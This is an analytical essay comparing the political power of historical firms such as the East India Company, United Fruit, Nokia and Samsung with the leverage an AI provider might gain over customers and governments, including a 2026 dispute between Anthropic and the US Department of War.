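Parliament intervened only eight years after the Company gained the right to Bengal's taxes, but took another 85 years to end Company rule. Its 1833 Act made the Company stop trading with Britain and China on its own account, though the Company's government in India kept its opium and salt monopolies. The Company governed most of India for another quarter of a century, directly or through allied princes, so its overseas trade in that period did not reflect its power.

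### Was the Company a government all along?

In *The Company-State* (2011), Philip Stern argues that the Company was already a government in the 1600s, because it ran courts, raised taxes and commanded soldiers in its settlements. He rejects older histories that describe a trading firm becoming a ruler almost by accident after Plassey. The war of 1686 supports his view, since the Company chose to fight an empire seventy years before Plassey.

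*Outsourcing Empire* (2020), by Andrew Phillips and J.C. Sharman, treats chartered trading companies as tools of expansion. European rulers couldn't afford to conquer and govern places months away by sea, so they left the work and the risk to investors.

As the Company grew through wars, it came to claim as its own the powers it had once treated as a privilege delegated by Crown and Parliament. The political scientist Swati Srivastava traced this change in *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), using the records of 16,740 meetings of the Company's managers and shareholders between 1678 and 1795.

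That finding is consistent with parts of all three accounts. The Company governed from early on, as Stern argues, under powers the state found it useful to delegate. But until 1757 it governed only a few coastal towns, and its directors in London hadn't ordered the conquest of Bengal. The older histories are right that the Company then changed very quickly.

The dispute affects when a warning would have been useful. On Stern's view, the time to worry was when the state gave the Company the right to use force, whatever the Company's size. If Phillips and Sharman are right, the state might not have wanted a warning, because the expansion served its purposes.

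### How small were they when they began to govern?

No one measured world output in 1757, but a rough estimate is possible. The East Indies supplied about 13% of British imports. If imports equaled a tenth of British output, and Britain produced 4% of world output, this trade was worth:

13% × 10% × 4% ≈ 0.05% of world output

The customs service used outdated prices, and the Company sold goods for about twice what it paid, so its revenue could have been closer to 0.1% of world output, though its value added would have been lower. The VOC was probably even smaller when it received its powers in 1602, since its capital was about 0.02% of a year's world output.

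Both figures are far below the Windfall Clause's 1% and Valenti's 0.25%. A warning threshold of 0.1% of world output, measured by revenue, might have flagged the East India Company in 1757, but today it would also flag Walmart, Amazon and dozens of other companies that don't govern anyone. Anthropic's run rate, at 0.063% of world output, is already in the range estimated for the Company at the time of Plassey.

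The Company's share of world output grew after it gained power. Bengal and its neighboring provinces had 20–30 million of the world's roughly 800 million people. If output per person there was about the world average, the Company went in eight years from selling 0.1% of world output to taxing a territory that produced about 3%. By 1820 it ruled much of India, which Baldwin ranks as the world's second-largest economy at the time.

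The Company's size relative to the world economy mattered much less than its strength relative to one local ruler. It had legal permission to make war, and it faced a divided government whose generals and bankers were willing to desert. It could also hire Indian soldiers and, after 1765, pay them out of Indian taxes. A rise in its share of world output would have been a result of the conquest, and so would have come too late to warn of it.

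Both companies ruled people abroad, and neither overthrew the government that had chartered it. Their history is therefore better evidence about the danger to weak foreign states than about the danger to a company's home country.

### How writers on AI use the precedent

Writers on AI now often make this comparison, usually to discuss the Company's powers rather than its economic size. The Star's *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too* (2026) points out that the Company minted coins and levied taxes, and argues that who captures the power from AI matters more than who captures the profits. The column suggests that a company with a monopoly on AI might be the most powerful in history. It adds that competition among several AI companies and with the state could intensify the struggle for power.

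According to StratNews Global's *Code, not cannons*, Allison Stanger's essay "The AI Raj" argues that technology companies are taking over government functions in information, infrastructure and money. In a passage that (Roughly) Daily reproduces, Stanger writes that the East India Company's transformation was so gradual that few people at the time noticed. That is hard to reconcile with events in Bengal, where the Company gained power through two battles and a treaty within eight years, and where Parliament soon wanted a share of the taxes.

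*The Invisible Charter* describes a slower process in which countries come to rely on AI models that they can't audit, copy or refuse, then adopt the developers' norms, and eventually lose control over how they think and decide. In Bengal, by contrast, the Company used soldiers and tax collectors. Indy Johar, quoted in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Company-State*, says that most companies today don't govern territory or collect taxes, and that their power lies in systems that governments and whole populations depend on.

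Other writers see the trading companies as servants of the state. The Week compares technology firms to the East India Company in this role, citing Nvidia under President Trump as an example. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (2026) likewise compares SpaceX to the East India companies, as private firms through which countries extend their power into new regions. If that is the better analogy, a government might protect a dangerously powerful AI company for the same reason that Britain renewed the East India Company's charter.

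William Dalrymple, who has written four books about the Company, argues that governments still have the tools to break up large technology firms but lack the nerve to use them, Common Dreams reports. Parliament also had regular opportunities to limit the Company, because its privileges expired about every twenty years. When the Company had to ask for them again in 1793, 1813 and 1833, Parliament could take some away. AI companies don't need a charter to operate, so a government that wants to limit them has to start the process itself.

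## What political power did firms gain when they dominated a national economy?

In the early 1950s the American banana company United Fruit produced about a tenth of Honduras's output and 8% of Costa Rica's. It was much less important to Guatemala's economy, yet the United States overthrew a Guatemalan government that had taken the company's land. Fifty years later Nokia produced roughly 4% of Finland's output, and it allegedly won a law on employees' email records by threatening to leave the country.

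Unlike the East India Company, none of these firms had a charter to rule anyone. To get what they wanted from governments, they had to persuade, bribe or threaten them, or get help from a more powerful state.

### United Fruit in Central America

The table uses the company's own accounts and rough national statistics, mostly for 1955.

| Country | Share of the economy | Share of export earnings | Share of central government revenue |
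|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 10% | 35% | Almost 10% |
| Costa Rica | 8% | 44% | 15% |
| Panama | About 5% | 72% | 12% |
| Guatemala | – | 14% | 2.5% |

United Fruit's share of the Honduran economy was more than four times General Motors' share of the US economy. But United Fruit's value added in Honduras was only about $20 million a year, or around 0.002% of world output.

Many accounts exaggerate the company's landholdings. UMBC's *Topic Background* puts them at more than 40% of Guatemala, but The Wire's *Before Venezuela's Oil, There Were Guatemala's Bananas* puts them at over 550,000 acres, about 2% of the country's 27 million.

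United Fruit's power in Guatemala came more from a railway. In the 1930s, the company's contract required it to build a port on the Pacific coast, which would have bankrupted the line that carried coffee across the mountains to the Atlantic. United Fruit rescued the railway, ended up with 42.6% of its shares, and got the government to drop the port requirement. The railway then charged United Fruit $60 per carload of bananas and its competitors $130. Some of the difference reflected lower costs, since United Fruit supplied its own cars and assembled its own trains. But coffee growers near the Pacific now depended on a railway whose dominant shareholder was a foreign company.

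In 1911, an American banana trader named Samuel Zemurray financed an armed expedition that helped return a former president of Honduras to power. The new government gave Zemurray land and tax exemptions. United Fruit bought his company in 1929, and he later ran United Fruit.

Guatemala's elected president, Jacobo Arbenz, began giving uncultivated land from large estates to peasants in 1952. Time's *Guatemala* reports that his government decided the next year to take 225,000 of the United Fruit Company's 300,000 acres at Tiquisate, leaving the company all the land it had planted. The government offered $600,000 for the land, based on the low values the company had declared to avoid tax, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2004). The US State Department demanded nearly $16 million on the company's behalf. In June 1954 a small force armed by the CIA invaded, and Arbenz resigned nine days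 later.

Historians disagree about how much the company contributed to the coup. It had hired the publicist Edward Bernays to persuade American journalists that Guatemala was turning communist. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles and his brother Allen, who ran the CIA, both owned its stock. Stephen Kinzer and Stephen Schlesinger argue in *Bitter Fruit* that the company played a decisive role, but The Foreign Service Journal says there is no proof that it helped organize or carry out the coup.

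American officials said the dispute was only about communism. In May 1954 the US ambassador advised Washington to "play down fruit company problem for present", in a telegram that the College of Wooster reproduces. The advice shows the company was an embarrassment, but not that its interests were the real motive.

Minutes of a National Security Council meeting the day before the invasion of Guatemala are better evidence of United Fruit's influence and its limits. A year earlier the Council had asked the Justice Department, on national security grounds, to hold back an antitrust suit against the company. At the meeting, President Eisenhower and John Foster Dulles wanted the suit to go ahead. Foster Dulles thought it might convince Central Americans that US policy didn't exist to protect the company. Allen Dulles preferred to wait a month, until the situation in Guatemala "would have been clarified".

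The Justice Department sued United Fruit in July, and the case ended in 1958 with a decree that made the company give up part of its business to create a competitor. After the coup, Guatemala's new government returned the company's land, but the company then donated almost 100,000 acres on the Pacific side to a government resettlement program. By the end of 1957, it was handing over another 110,000 acres on the Atlantic side.

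United Fruit had less political power in Costa Rica than in Guatemala, although we would expect the opposite if size determined political power. Costa Rica negotiated a contract that raised the company's income tax rate from 15% to 30%, and the Costa Rican government survived. United Fruit's power over Guatemala depended heavily on Washington's fear of communism, which the company could encourage but didn't control.

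### Oil in Iran

Britain had controlled the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company since a 1914 Act of Parliament, so the company didn't have to persuade a foreign government to take an interest, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Anglo-Persian Oil Company*. Oil made up more than 60% of Iran's exports in most years between 1921 and 1941. But it never supplied more than 15% of government revenue from 1910 to 1950, according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Economy ix. In the Pahlavi Period*. Time's *Iran* gives a higher share, at least a sixth to a fifth, while The Nation's *Iran's Fabulous Oil…and Other Popular Fables* puts it at about 10% in 1948–49, or $30 million.

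Iran's government received so little because the company kept most of the export earnings and paid the government a fixed royalty of four shillings a ton. Between 1939 and 1948, world oil prices doubled, while Iran's receipts per ton fell by about 18%. Britain earned more from taxing the company than Iran did from its own oil.

Iran nationalized its oil industry in 1951 under Prime Minister Mohammad Mosaddegh. Britain froze Iran's sterling accounts, stopped exporting sugar, iron and steel to Iran, and kept Iranian oil off world markets. Production fell from 32.5 million tons in 1950 to about 1 million in 1952. Other Middle Eastern countries quickly made up the shortfall, so Iran's customers had little reason to press for a settlement. Britain and the United States helped overthrow Mosaddegh in August 1953.

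The company didn't get its monopoly back. Under the 1954 agreement, it kept 40% of the rights to manage Iranian oil, other Western companies took 60%, and Iran received about half the profits (Historical Association, *Lesson 2 worksheet*). Iran's foreign exchange revenue from oil rose to $139 million in 1955 and $359 million in 1960. The coup put foreign companies back in control of the oil, but on terms much closer to those other oil producers had already won.

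### Union Minière and Katanga

Union Minière, the Belgian company that had mined the Congo's uranium, held a monopoly on mining in Katanga province. The holding company behind it, the Société Générale de Belgique, also had stakes in diamonds and much of the rest of the Congolese economy (Declercq, 2023).

*The Secession of Katanga, 1960–1963* reports that nearly half of the Congo's tax revenue came from Katanga. An encyclopedia entry, *Union Minière du Haut-Katanga*, attributes half of government revenue, and at times as much as 66%, to the company alone. Those figures might fit some colonial boom years, but they are too high for 1960 if the whole province supplied less than half.

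On 11 July 1960, eleven days after the Congo became independent, the provincial leader Moïse Tshombe declared Katanga a separate country. Union Minière paid its taxes to him instead of the central government. Belgium sent officers and advisers, and white mercenaries led his army. MIT's *Cascon Case CON* describes how United Nations troops attacked in September 1961, agreed to a truce, and attacked again in December. Between the two attacks, the Congo's army invaded and lost. Tshombe surrendered in January 1963.

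Retrospect Journal's *Beyond the 'Puppet State'* (2026) questions the view, held by many scholars, that Katanga was a puppet state for Western business. Tshombe presented secession as a matter of ethnic nationalism and anti-communism. Katanga also had its own financial reason to leave, since it supplied nearly half of the country's taxes. But Tshombe's party had absorbed the European settlers' party in 1959, and it is hard to see how he could have paid for an army without the company's money.

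The Congolese government nationalized Union Minière's assets in January 1967. Radio Kinshasa presented this as a step toward economic independence for all of Africa (Van den Borre, 2023). But the new state company lacked the staff to run the mines and sell the metal. The government still needed the Belgians' expertise, and the state company soon paid a sister company of Union Minière to help with both tasks.

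### Nokia and Novo Nordisk

Nokia accounted for over 20% of Finland's exports, a third of its research spending, and about a quarter of its nearly 6% growth in 2000, according to The Irish Times' *Finns riding on the shoulders of giant offspring*. Nokia therefore contributed about 1.5 percentage points of growth. ETLA (2012), a Finnish research institute, calculated from value added that Nokia also produced a quarter of the country's growth from 1998 to 2007. *NOKIA* (Ali-Yrkkö, Paija and colleagues, 2000) describes a wider shift in Finland from an economy based on raw materials, energy and capital to one based on knowledge.

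Nokia paid as much as 23% of Finland's corporate tax in the decade to 2007, according to MacSurfer's *How Nokia's Lumia hopes carry the weight of a nation*. Corporate tax was only about a tenth of all Finnish tax revenue, so Nokia's share of the total was perhaps 2–3%. But in the city of Salo, Nokia paid 95% of corporate taxes in 2010.

Nokia's main leverage over Finland was that it could leave. Only 1.47% of its sales were in Finland, and foreigners owned more than 90% of its shares. Global Policy Forum describes fears of a pullout in 2002 and a growing conflict between Finland's high taxes and the international competition Nokia faced. In 2009 parliament passed a law, nicknamed "Lex Nokia", that let employers who suspected leaks of company secrets examine records of whom their staff emailed. The newspaper Helsingin Sanomat reported that Nokia had threatened to leave if the law didn't pass,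 which Nokia denied.

If the newspaper was right, the threat worked, but the resulting law was fairly narrow. The threat also couldn't protect Nokia from competition. After Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, Nokia's phone business collapsed, and the company's tax payments fell from €1.1 billion in 2008 to €209 million in 2011. Microsoft bought the phone business in 2014. *Finland*, an essay on small economies that rely on a few firms, links the collapse to more than a decade of stagnation.

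Denmark similarly depends on Novo Nordisk, which makes the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. Pharmaceuticals made up about 5% of the Danish economy in 2023, and Novo Nordisk probably accounted for most of that, according to Bloomberg's *Novo Nordisk’s Growth Camouflages Weak Spots in Danish Economy*. Arabian Business reports that Danish output grew 1.3% in the first three quarters of that year but would have shrunk 0.5% without the pharmaceutical industry. Those figures overstate activity inside Denmark, because GDP also includes the Danish owner's earnings on some goods made abroad. In their IMF study of the company's effect on growth, Komatsuzaki and Jiang note how much it relies on foreign production.

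Danish officials follow Novo Nordisk's performance closely. Bloomberg Law's *Danish Central Bank Cuts Outlook Amid Novo Troubles, Tariffs* (2025) reports that the central bank lowered its 2025 growth forecast from 3.6% to 2%, partly because of the company's weaker prospects. Growth turned out to be 2.9%, but FXStreet's *Denmark* reports that value added would have grown only 1.7% without the pharmaceutical industry. This dependence hasn't made the government obedient to the company. In 2024 Denmark restricted subsidies for Ozempic, so patients had to try cheaper drugs first.

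### Samsung's share of South Korea

Statista's *South Korea Samsung Group's revenue as a share of GDP* puts Samsung's revenue at 22.4% of South Korean GDP in 2022. Such figures divide Samsung's sales, including sales to foreign customers and the value of suppliers' parts, by the value added in one country. They therefore don't show that Samsung produced a fifth of the economy, as journalists often imply. The result also depends on which affiliates and accounts one uses. Lee, in *Samsung Group's Significant Impact on the Korean Economy*, gets 18% for early 2018, and SamMobile reports 13% for 2024.

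We can make a rough correction using the group's largest company, Samsung Electronics. It had revenue of about 302 trillion won in 2022 and paid contractors 219.8 trillion, by KED Global's figures:

302 − 219.8 ≈ 82 trillion won, or 27% of revenue

If the whole group had the same ratio, its value added would be:

22.4% × 27% ≈ 6% of GDP

Some of that belongs to other countries' GDP, since Samsung has large factories abroad. KED Global reports that 60–70% of the money Samsung paid out from 2018 to 2022 probably stayed in South Korea, which would make the domestic share about 4%. That estimate could be too low, because payments to contractors may include new factory equipment, which value added doesn't subtract. A range of 4–6% seems reasonable, similar to Nokia's share of Finland's GDP at its peak. Kim, in *Samsung Leading the Korean Economy*, reports that Samsung Electronics alone made about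 a fifth of the country's exports in 2021.

Samsung has been more politically successful than Nokia. Its chairman, Lee Kun-hee, was convicted in 1996 of bribing a former president and pardoned in 1997. He was convicted of tax evasion in 2008, and another president pardoned him in 2009 so he could help with South Korea's bid for the Winter Olympics.

His son, Lee Jae-yong, went to prison in 2017 for bribing President Park Geun-hye through payments that benefited her close friend. Prosecutors said he wanted support for a merger that would strengthen his control of the group, and the state pension fund had voted for it. He spent about a year and a half in prison altogether. President Yoon Suk Yeol pardoned him in 2022, and the government cited the need to overcome an economic crisis.

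The pardons are good evidence that size can protect a company's leaders from punishment. But prosecutors did bring the cases, and Samsung couldn't stop South Korea's parliament and courts from removing President Park over the scandal, even though it had been able to buy favors from her government.

### Standard Oil and a stronger state

John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil refined about 90% of American oil around 1880, but it was small compared with the whole economy. Its profits from 1882 to 1906 averaged about $34 million a year, roughly 0.2% of US output. It used its size to get secret discounts from railroads. Letters published in 1908 revealed that one of its executives had paid Joseph Foraker, a serving US senator. The revelation helped end Foraker's career.

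Standard Oil resisted regulation for a long time. Ohio's supreme court ordered Standard Oil of Ohio to leave the trust in 1892, but the owners reorganized and eventually put the business under a New Jersey holding company. The federal government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court split the company into 34 firms. By then competition had already cut its share of refining to about 65%. The break-up ended a single management's control of the business but didn't reduce the owners' wealth. Rockefeller kept his shares in the new firms and became richer as their value rose.

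### Do larger firms usually get their way?

Famous cases can't show how often large firms gain political power. In *Politically Connected Firms*, Faccio (2006) looked for politicians and their close associates among the major shareholders and top managers of 20,202 listed companies in 47 countries. Fewer than 3% of the companies had such a connection, but they made up almost 8% of total market value, so they were worth about three times the average. Connected firms may be larger because large firms attract politicians or because politicians help firms grow. Connections were more common in more corrupt countries.

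Mergers are better evidence of what happens when a firm grows. In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti compared American mergers with lobbying records from 1999 to 2017 and found that mergers were associated with more lobbying. This suggests that firms tried harder to influence policy after merging, though they may not have been more successful.

Lower taxes are one measure of a firm's political success. Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, found that a 1% increase in an American firm's lobbying spending predicted an effective tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower the next year. This can't hold for large increases, because even at 0.5 points per 1%, spending 70% more on lobbying would eliminate a 35% tax rate. Being large doesn't reliably lower a firm's taxes. Zimmerman (1983), in *Taxes and Firm Size*, found that the largest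 American firms paid higher effective rates than others, perhaps because they attracted more political attention.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak relationship between each side's resources and who won. Large companies often opposed each other, and usually the policy didn't change. The outcome could be different on an issue where one firm faced only scattered opponents.

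*Coups, Corporations, and Classified Information* (Dube, Kaplan and Naidu, 2011) measured how the share prices of companies such as United Fruit and Anglo-Iranian moved when US officials secretly authorized coups against governments that had taken the companies' property. A fully nationalized company's shares rose about 9% more than expected within four days of the authorization. Investors apparently learned of the plans and thought the coups would be worth a lot to the companies. The price rises don't show whether the companies had asked for the coups.

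The closest large studies on democracy concern dependence on oil, not on a single firm. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over a much longer period and found that they didn't generally become less democratic as they relied more on resources.

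### What separates the strong cases from the weak ones

| Company | Economic position | What it gained | Main means | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Fruit, Guatemala | 14% of exports, 2% of land | Return of its land | US-backed coup, 1954 | Antitrust decree, 1958 |
| United Fruit, Honduras | 10% of output, 35% of exports | Land and tax exemptions | An armed expedition in 1911, by a firm it later bought | Had to accept unions after a 1954 strike |
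| Anglo-Iranian | Over 60% of exports, up to 15–20% of public revenue | 40% of its old role | British embargo, US–British coup | Lost its monopoly |
| Union Minière | Main firm in a province with nearly 50% of tax revenue | Two and a half years under a friendly government | Taxes paid to Katanga, Belgian support | Nationalized in 1967 |
| Nokia | About 4% of output, over 20% of exports | Perhaps one law on email records | Alleged threat to leave | Phone business collapsed |
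| Samsung | About 4–6% of output, a fifth of exports | Pardons, support for a merger | Bribes, economic importance | Still dominant |
| Novo Nordisk | Most of an industry with about 5% of output | Close official attention | Economic importance | Growth slowed in 2025 |
| Standard Oil | 90% of refining, profits of 0.2% of output | Railroad discounts, friendly politicians | Bargaining power, payments | Broken up in 1911 |

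The clearest difference between the two groups is that a foreign government much stronger than the host country's helped the companies in Guatemala, Iran and Katanga, but no such government helped Nokia in Finland or Standard Oil in the United States. Shares of output and exports don't separate the groups. For example, Nokia had a larger share of Finland's exports than United Fruit had of Guatemala's. The three crises also all happened between 1951 and 1963, when fear of communism made Western governments unusually willing to intervene, so they may be better evidence about the Cold War than about large firms.

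Weak institutions made intervention easier. Guatemala's democracy was ten years old, and the Congo had been independent for less than two weeks when Katanga seceded. South Korea is an intermediate case because its courts convicted Samsung's leaders but its presidents pardoned them.

What a company owns affects which threats it can make. Nokia could move engineers and offices abroad, so its obvious threat was to leave. A company can't move a copper mine, an oil field or a banana plantation, so it has much more reason to fight over who governs the land. Owning a railway or refinery also gives a company power over people who don't work for it.

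Control of public revenue seems more dangerous than control of exports. Oil dominated Iran's exports, but the state got so little of the money that Mosaddegh's government could survive for two years with almost no oil revenue. In Katanga, one company's taxes could pay for a rival government as soon as the company redirected them.

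## How much leverage does a single AI provider gain when others depend on it?

A supplier with a tiny share of output can still be powerful if its customers would lose a lot without it and couldn't quickly replace it. The economist Albert Hirschman made this argument in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined how Nazi Germany gained influence over southeastern Europe. He called this kind of power the "influence effect" of trade and distinguished it from the "supply effect", the extra goods a country can use to make itself stronger. A share of output comes closer to measuring the supply effect.

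In 1938 Germany accounted for more than half of Bulgaria's trade, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of Germany's. Germany could have ended the trade with little economic harm to itself, but Bulgaria would have had to find new buyers for most of its exports. Germany made that harder by paying more than the world price for some farm products, so growers who relied on German buyers couldn't easily sell elsewhere.

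Cheap AI can similarly make customers more dependent on a provider, which gives the provider more leverage even as its share of output falls. The London law firm pays $10 million a year for a model that adds $30 million to its billings, so losing the model would cost it $20 million a year. If the provider halved its price, its sales to the firm would fall to $5 million a year, but the firm would lose $25 million a year without the model.

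### How much output depends on one supplier?

The economist Charles Hulten showed in 1978 how to estimate the effect of one supplier on a whole economy. In an economy with competitive markets, and for small changes:

% change in output ≈ (supplier's sales ÷ GDP) × % change in supplier's productivity

Hulten's theorem uses sales, even though they overstate a firm's own contribution to GDP. In the jumper economy, the shop's value added was only a quarter of GDP, but every jumper passed through the shop. If it started losing 1% of its stock, consumers would get 1% fewer jumpers.

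If an AI provider's sales equal 0.1% of US GDP, or about $33 billion, Hulten's theorem implies that a 10% fall in its productivity would lower US output by only 0.01%. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi showed in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (2019) that this approximation can be badly wrong for large shocks, because the loss grows much faster than the shock when customers have poor substitutes. Allowing for this almost tripled their estimate of how much the oil shocks of the 1970s reduced world output.

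A simple version of their argument treats output as a combination of AI and everything else. If the supply of AI falls to a fraction *a* of its previous level, and nothing else changes, output becomes this fraction of what it was:

(1 − *s* + *s* × *a*^((*σ* − 1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ* − 1))

Here *s* is AI's initial share of spending (0.1%), and *σ* measures how easily other things can replace AI. The table shows how much output falls.

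| Fall in AI supply | Hulten's approximation | Easy substitution (*σ* = 5) | Hard substitution (*σ* = 0.5) | Very hard substitution (*σ* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 50% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.37% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 0.11% | 0.89% | 45% |

If customers can easily replace AI with something else, a 90% cut in its supply would cost the United States about $34 billion a year, roughly the provider's sales. If replacing it is hard, the cut would cost about $290 billion. Customers would then bid up the price of the remaining AI about a hundredfold, raising AI's share of spending from 0.1% to 1%. A supplier's sales are therefore a poor guide to its importance, because they reflect the price customers pay when the product is plentiful.

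The 45% loss is far too high for AI today. The US economy functioned without ChatGPT until late 2022, and Korinek and colleagues estimate that people now use AI for about 1.4% of American work. If all of that work stopped, output would fall by a little under 1%, unless the stoppage held up other work. That is close to the loss in the hard-substitution column, but it would require every AI provider to disappear at once. If only one disappeared, its customers could switch to the others, so the loss should be closer to the one in the easy-substitution column.

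The cost also depends on how long customers take to find a replacement. A 90% cut with hard substitution would cost about $11 billion if they found one within two weeks, but $146 billion if it took them six months.

### When is a threat to cut someone off credible?

A provider also loses money when it cuts off a customer. The AI company would lose the $2 million a year in profit it makes from the law firm. The firm would lose about $0.8 million if it could move to an equally good rival in two weeks, and $20 million if switching took a year. The firm's loss would equal one year of the AI company's lost profit if switching took about five weeks.

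A large provider might accept the loss anyway. The law firm's $10 million is about 0.01% of Anthropic's run rate, so a company of that size could drop the firm as easily as Germany could have dropped Bulgaria. But it couldn't drop all its customers without losing its whole business, and threatening one would encourage the others to find a second supplier.

The coding-tool startup Windsurf faced this kind of threat in June 2025. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy the startup. Windsurf had to look for capacity elsewhere and promoted Google's model to its users. Anthropic restored access after the OpenAI deal collapsed and another company bought Windsurf.

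A provider can also gain leverage by deciding who gets a new model first. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that OpenAI gave companies including Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put their competitors at a disadvantage. A law firm that got each new model six months after its rivals could lose clients even though it still had access to every model eventually.

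### How dependent are customers now?

At the end of 2023, products using OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's, accounted for 69% of spending on generative AI, and Google accounted for 7%. The investment firm Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, estimated that by 2025 Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. These estimates cover somewhat different markets, but Anthropic's move ahead of OpenAI is consistent with their latest run rates.

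The 2025 shares give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,770, a level American regulators would call highly concentrated. But the index doesn't measure how easily customers could leave. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 corporate technology chiefs in 2025, and 37% said they used five or more models. A company that already has accounts with several providers can move some of its work quickly.

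Relatively few customers switch AI providers. Menlo Ventures found in mid-2025 that 11% of the businesses it surveyed had changed providers in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. Some of those that stayed may have been satisfied, but technology chiefs told Andreessen Horowitz that switching was getting harder as they built AI agents, because instructions and tests written for one model often needed reworking for another.

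Italy's ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 offers rare evidence of what happens when people suddenly lose access to AI. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared Italian programmers with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, as many people used software that got around the ban. In a later study with more programmers, they found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better work. People had used ChatGPT for only a few months by then, so the ban is weak evidence of how losing access would affect businesses that have since reorganized around AI.

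Ordinary outages are usually too short to give a provider much leverage. If the law firm lost its model for one working day out of 250, it would lose at most $120,000 in extra billings, and it could probably catch up on some of the work later.

### Anthropic and the US Department of War

In 2026 the US government tried to make Anthropic accept new contract terms by threatening its business. The dispute is one of the best tests so far of who depends on whom. The US District Court for the Northern District of California describes it in detail in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

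US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) says they relied on it for mission-critical work such as intelligence analysis. Anthropic's main agreement with the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) was worth up to $200 million over two years, about 0.1% of Anthropic's present run rate.

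In fall 2025 the department asked for the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare and that existing law hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI made possible.

On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats conflicted, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

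Anthropic's only real threat was to refuse the new terms, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Hegseth said the Pentagon had many other vendors. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and xAI also had Pentagon contracts, and that Anthropic was the only one of the four not supplying a new internal military network.

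Officials nevertheless accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations. Under Secretary Emil Michael said the company's leaders had told the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to the restrictions. But the district court found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, change a deployed model or shut it down. The department had its own copy of Claude and could test it before use. An ordinary customer is in a weaker position because the provider usually runs the model and can end access at any time.

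Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Department of War. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management suspended access to Claude the same day, and the Treasury removed it within a week. The Department of War gave its own offices 180 days to remove it. This suggests that switching takes days for general office use and perhaps months for military systems, though blocking a model is easier than replacing the work it did. Three days after Trump's order, the health department was still telling staff to identify alternatives.

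The government's greatest leverage came from its power over Anthropic's other customers. Anthropic feared that the full restrictions would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least 20 times what the Pentagon agreement could pay in a year. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Switching also cost contractors money. Industry Trade Associations' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) describes significant compliance burdens, and the court quotes the associations on terminated contracts and products that companies had to redesign.

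The formal designation was narrower than Hegseth's announcement. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts and did not affect the vast majority of customers.

The courts disagreed about whether the government had acted lawfully. The district court suspended the measures in March and ruled in August that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. But, as Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, the department had also designated the company a supply chain risk under a separate law. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority thought the department had good grounds to see Claude as a security risk.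 The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* suggest that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

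Neither side got the terms it wanted. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost its contracts with the department. Its revenue kept growing rapidly despite its fears, but the March injunction had suspended most of the measures. The government still wanted Anthropic's best technology. On March 4, a day after Hegseth formally designated the company a risk, Michael wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, White House officials discussed working together on it, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

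The government could replace Claude for much of its ordinary work. Anthropic gained more bargaining power from a model with capabilities that competitors lacked, but that power lasts only until competitors match those capabilities.

### Will one provider become harder to replace?

Korinek and Vipra expect economies of scale to push the AI market toward fewer companies. Developing a leading model is very expensive, but serving another customer is comparatively cheap. If a developer keeps a fraction *g* of its revenue after running costs, and has to spend *F* a year developing models, then the number of equal-sized developers that a market of size *M* can support is about:

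*M* × *g* / *F*

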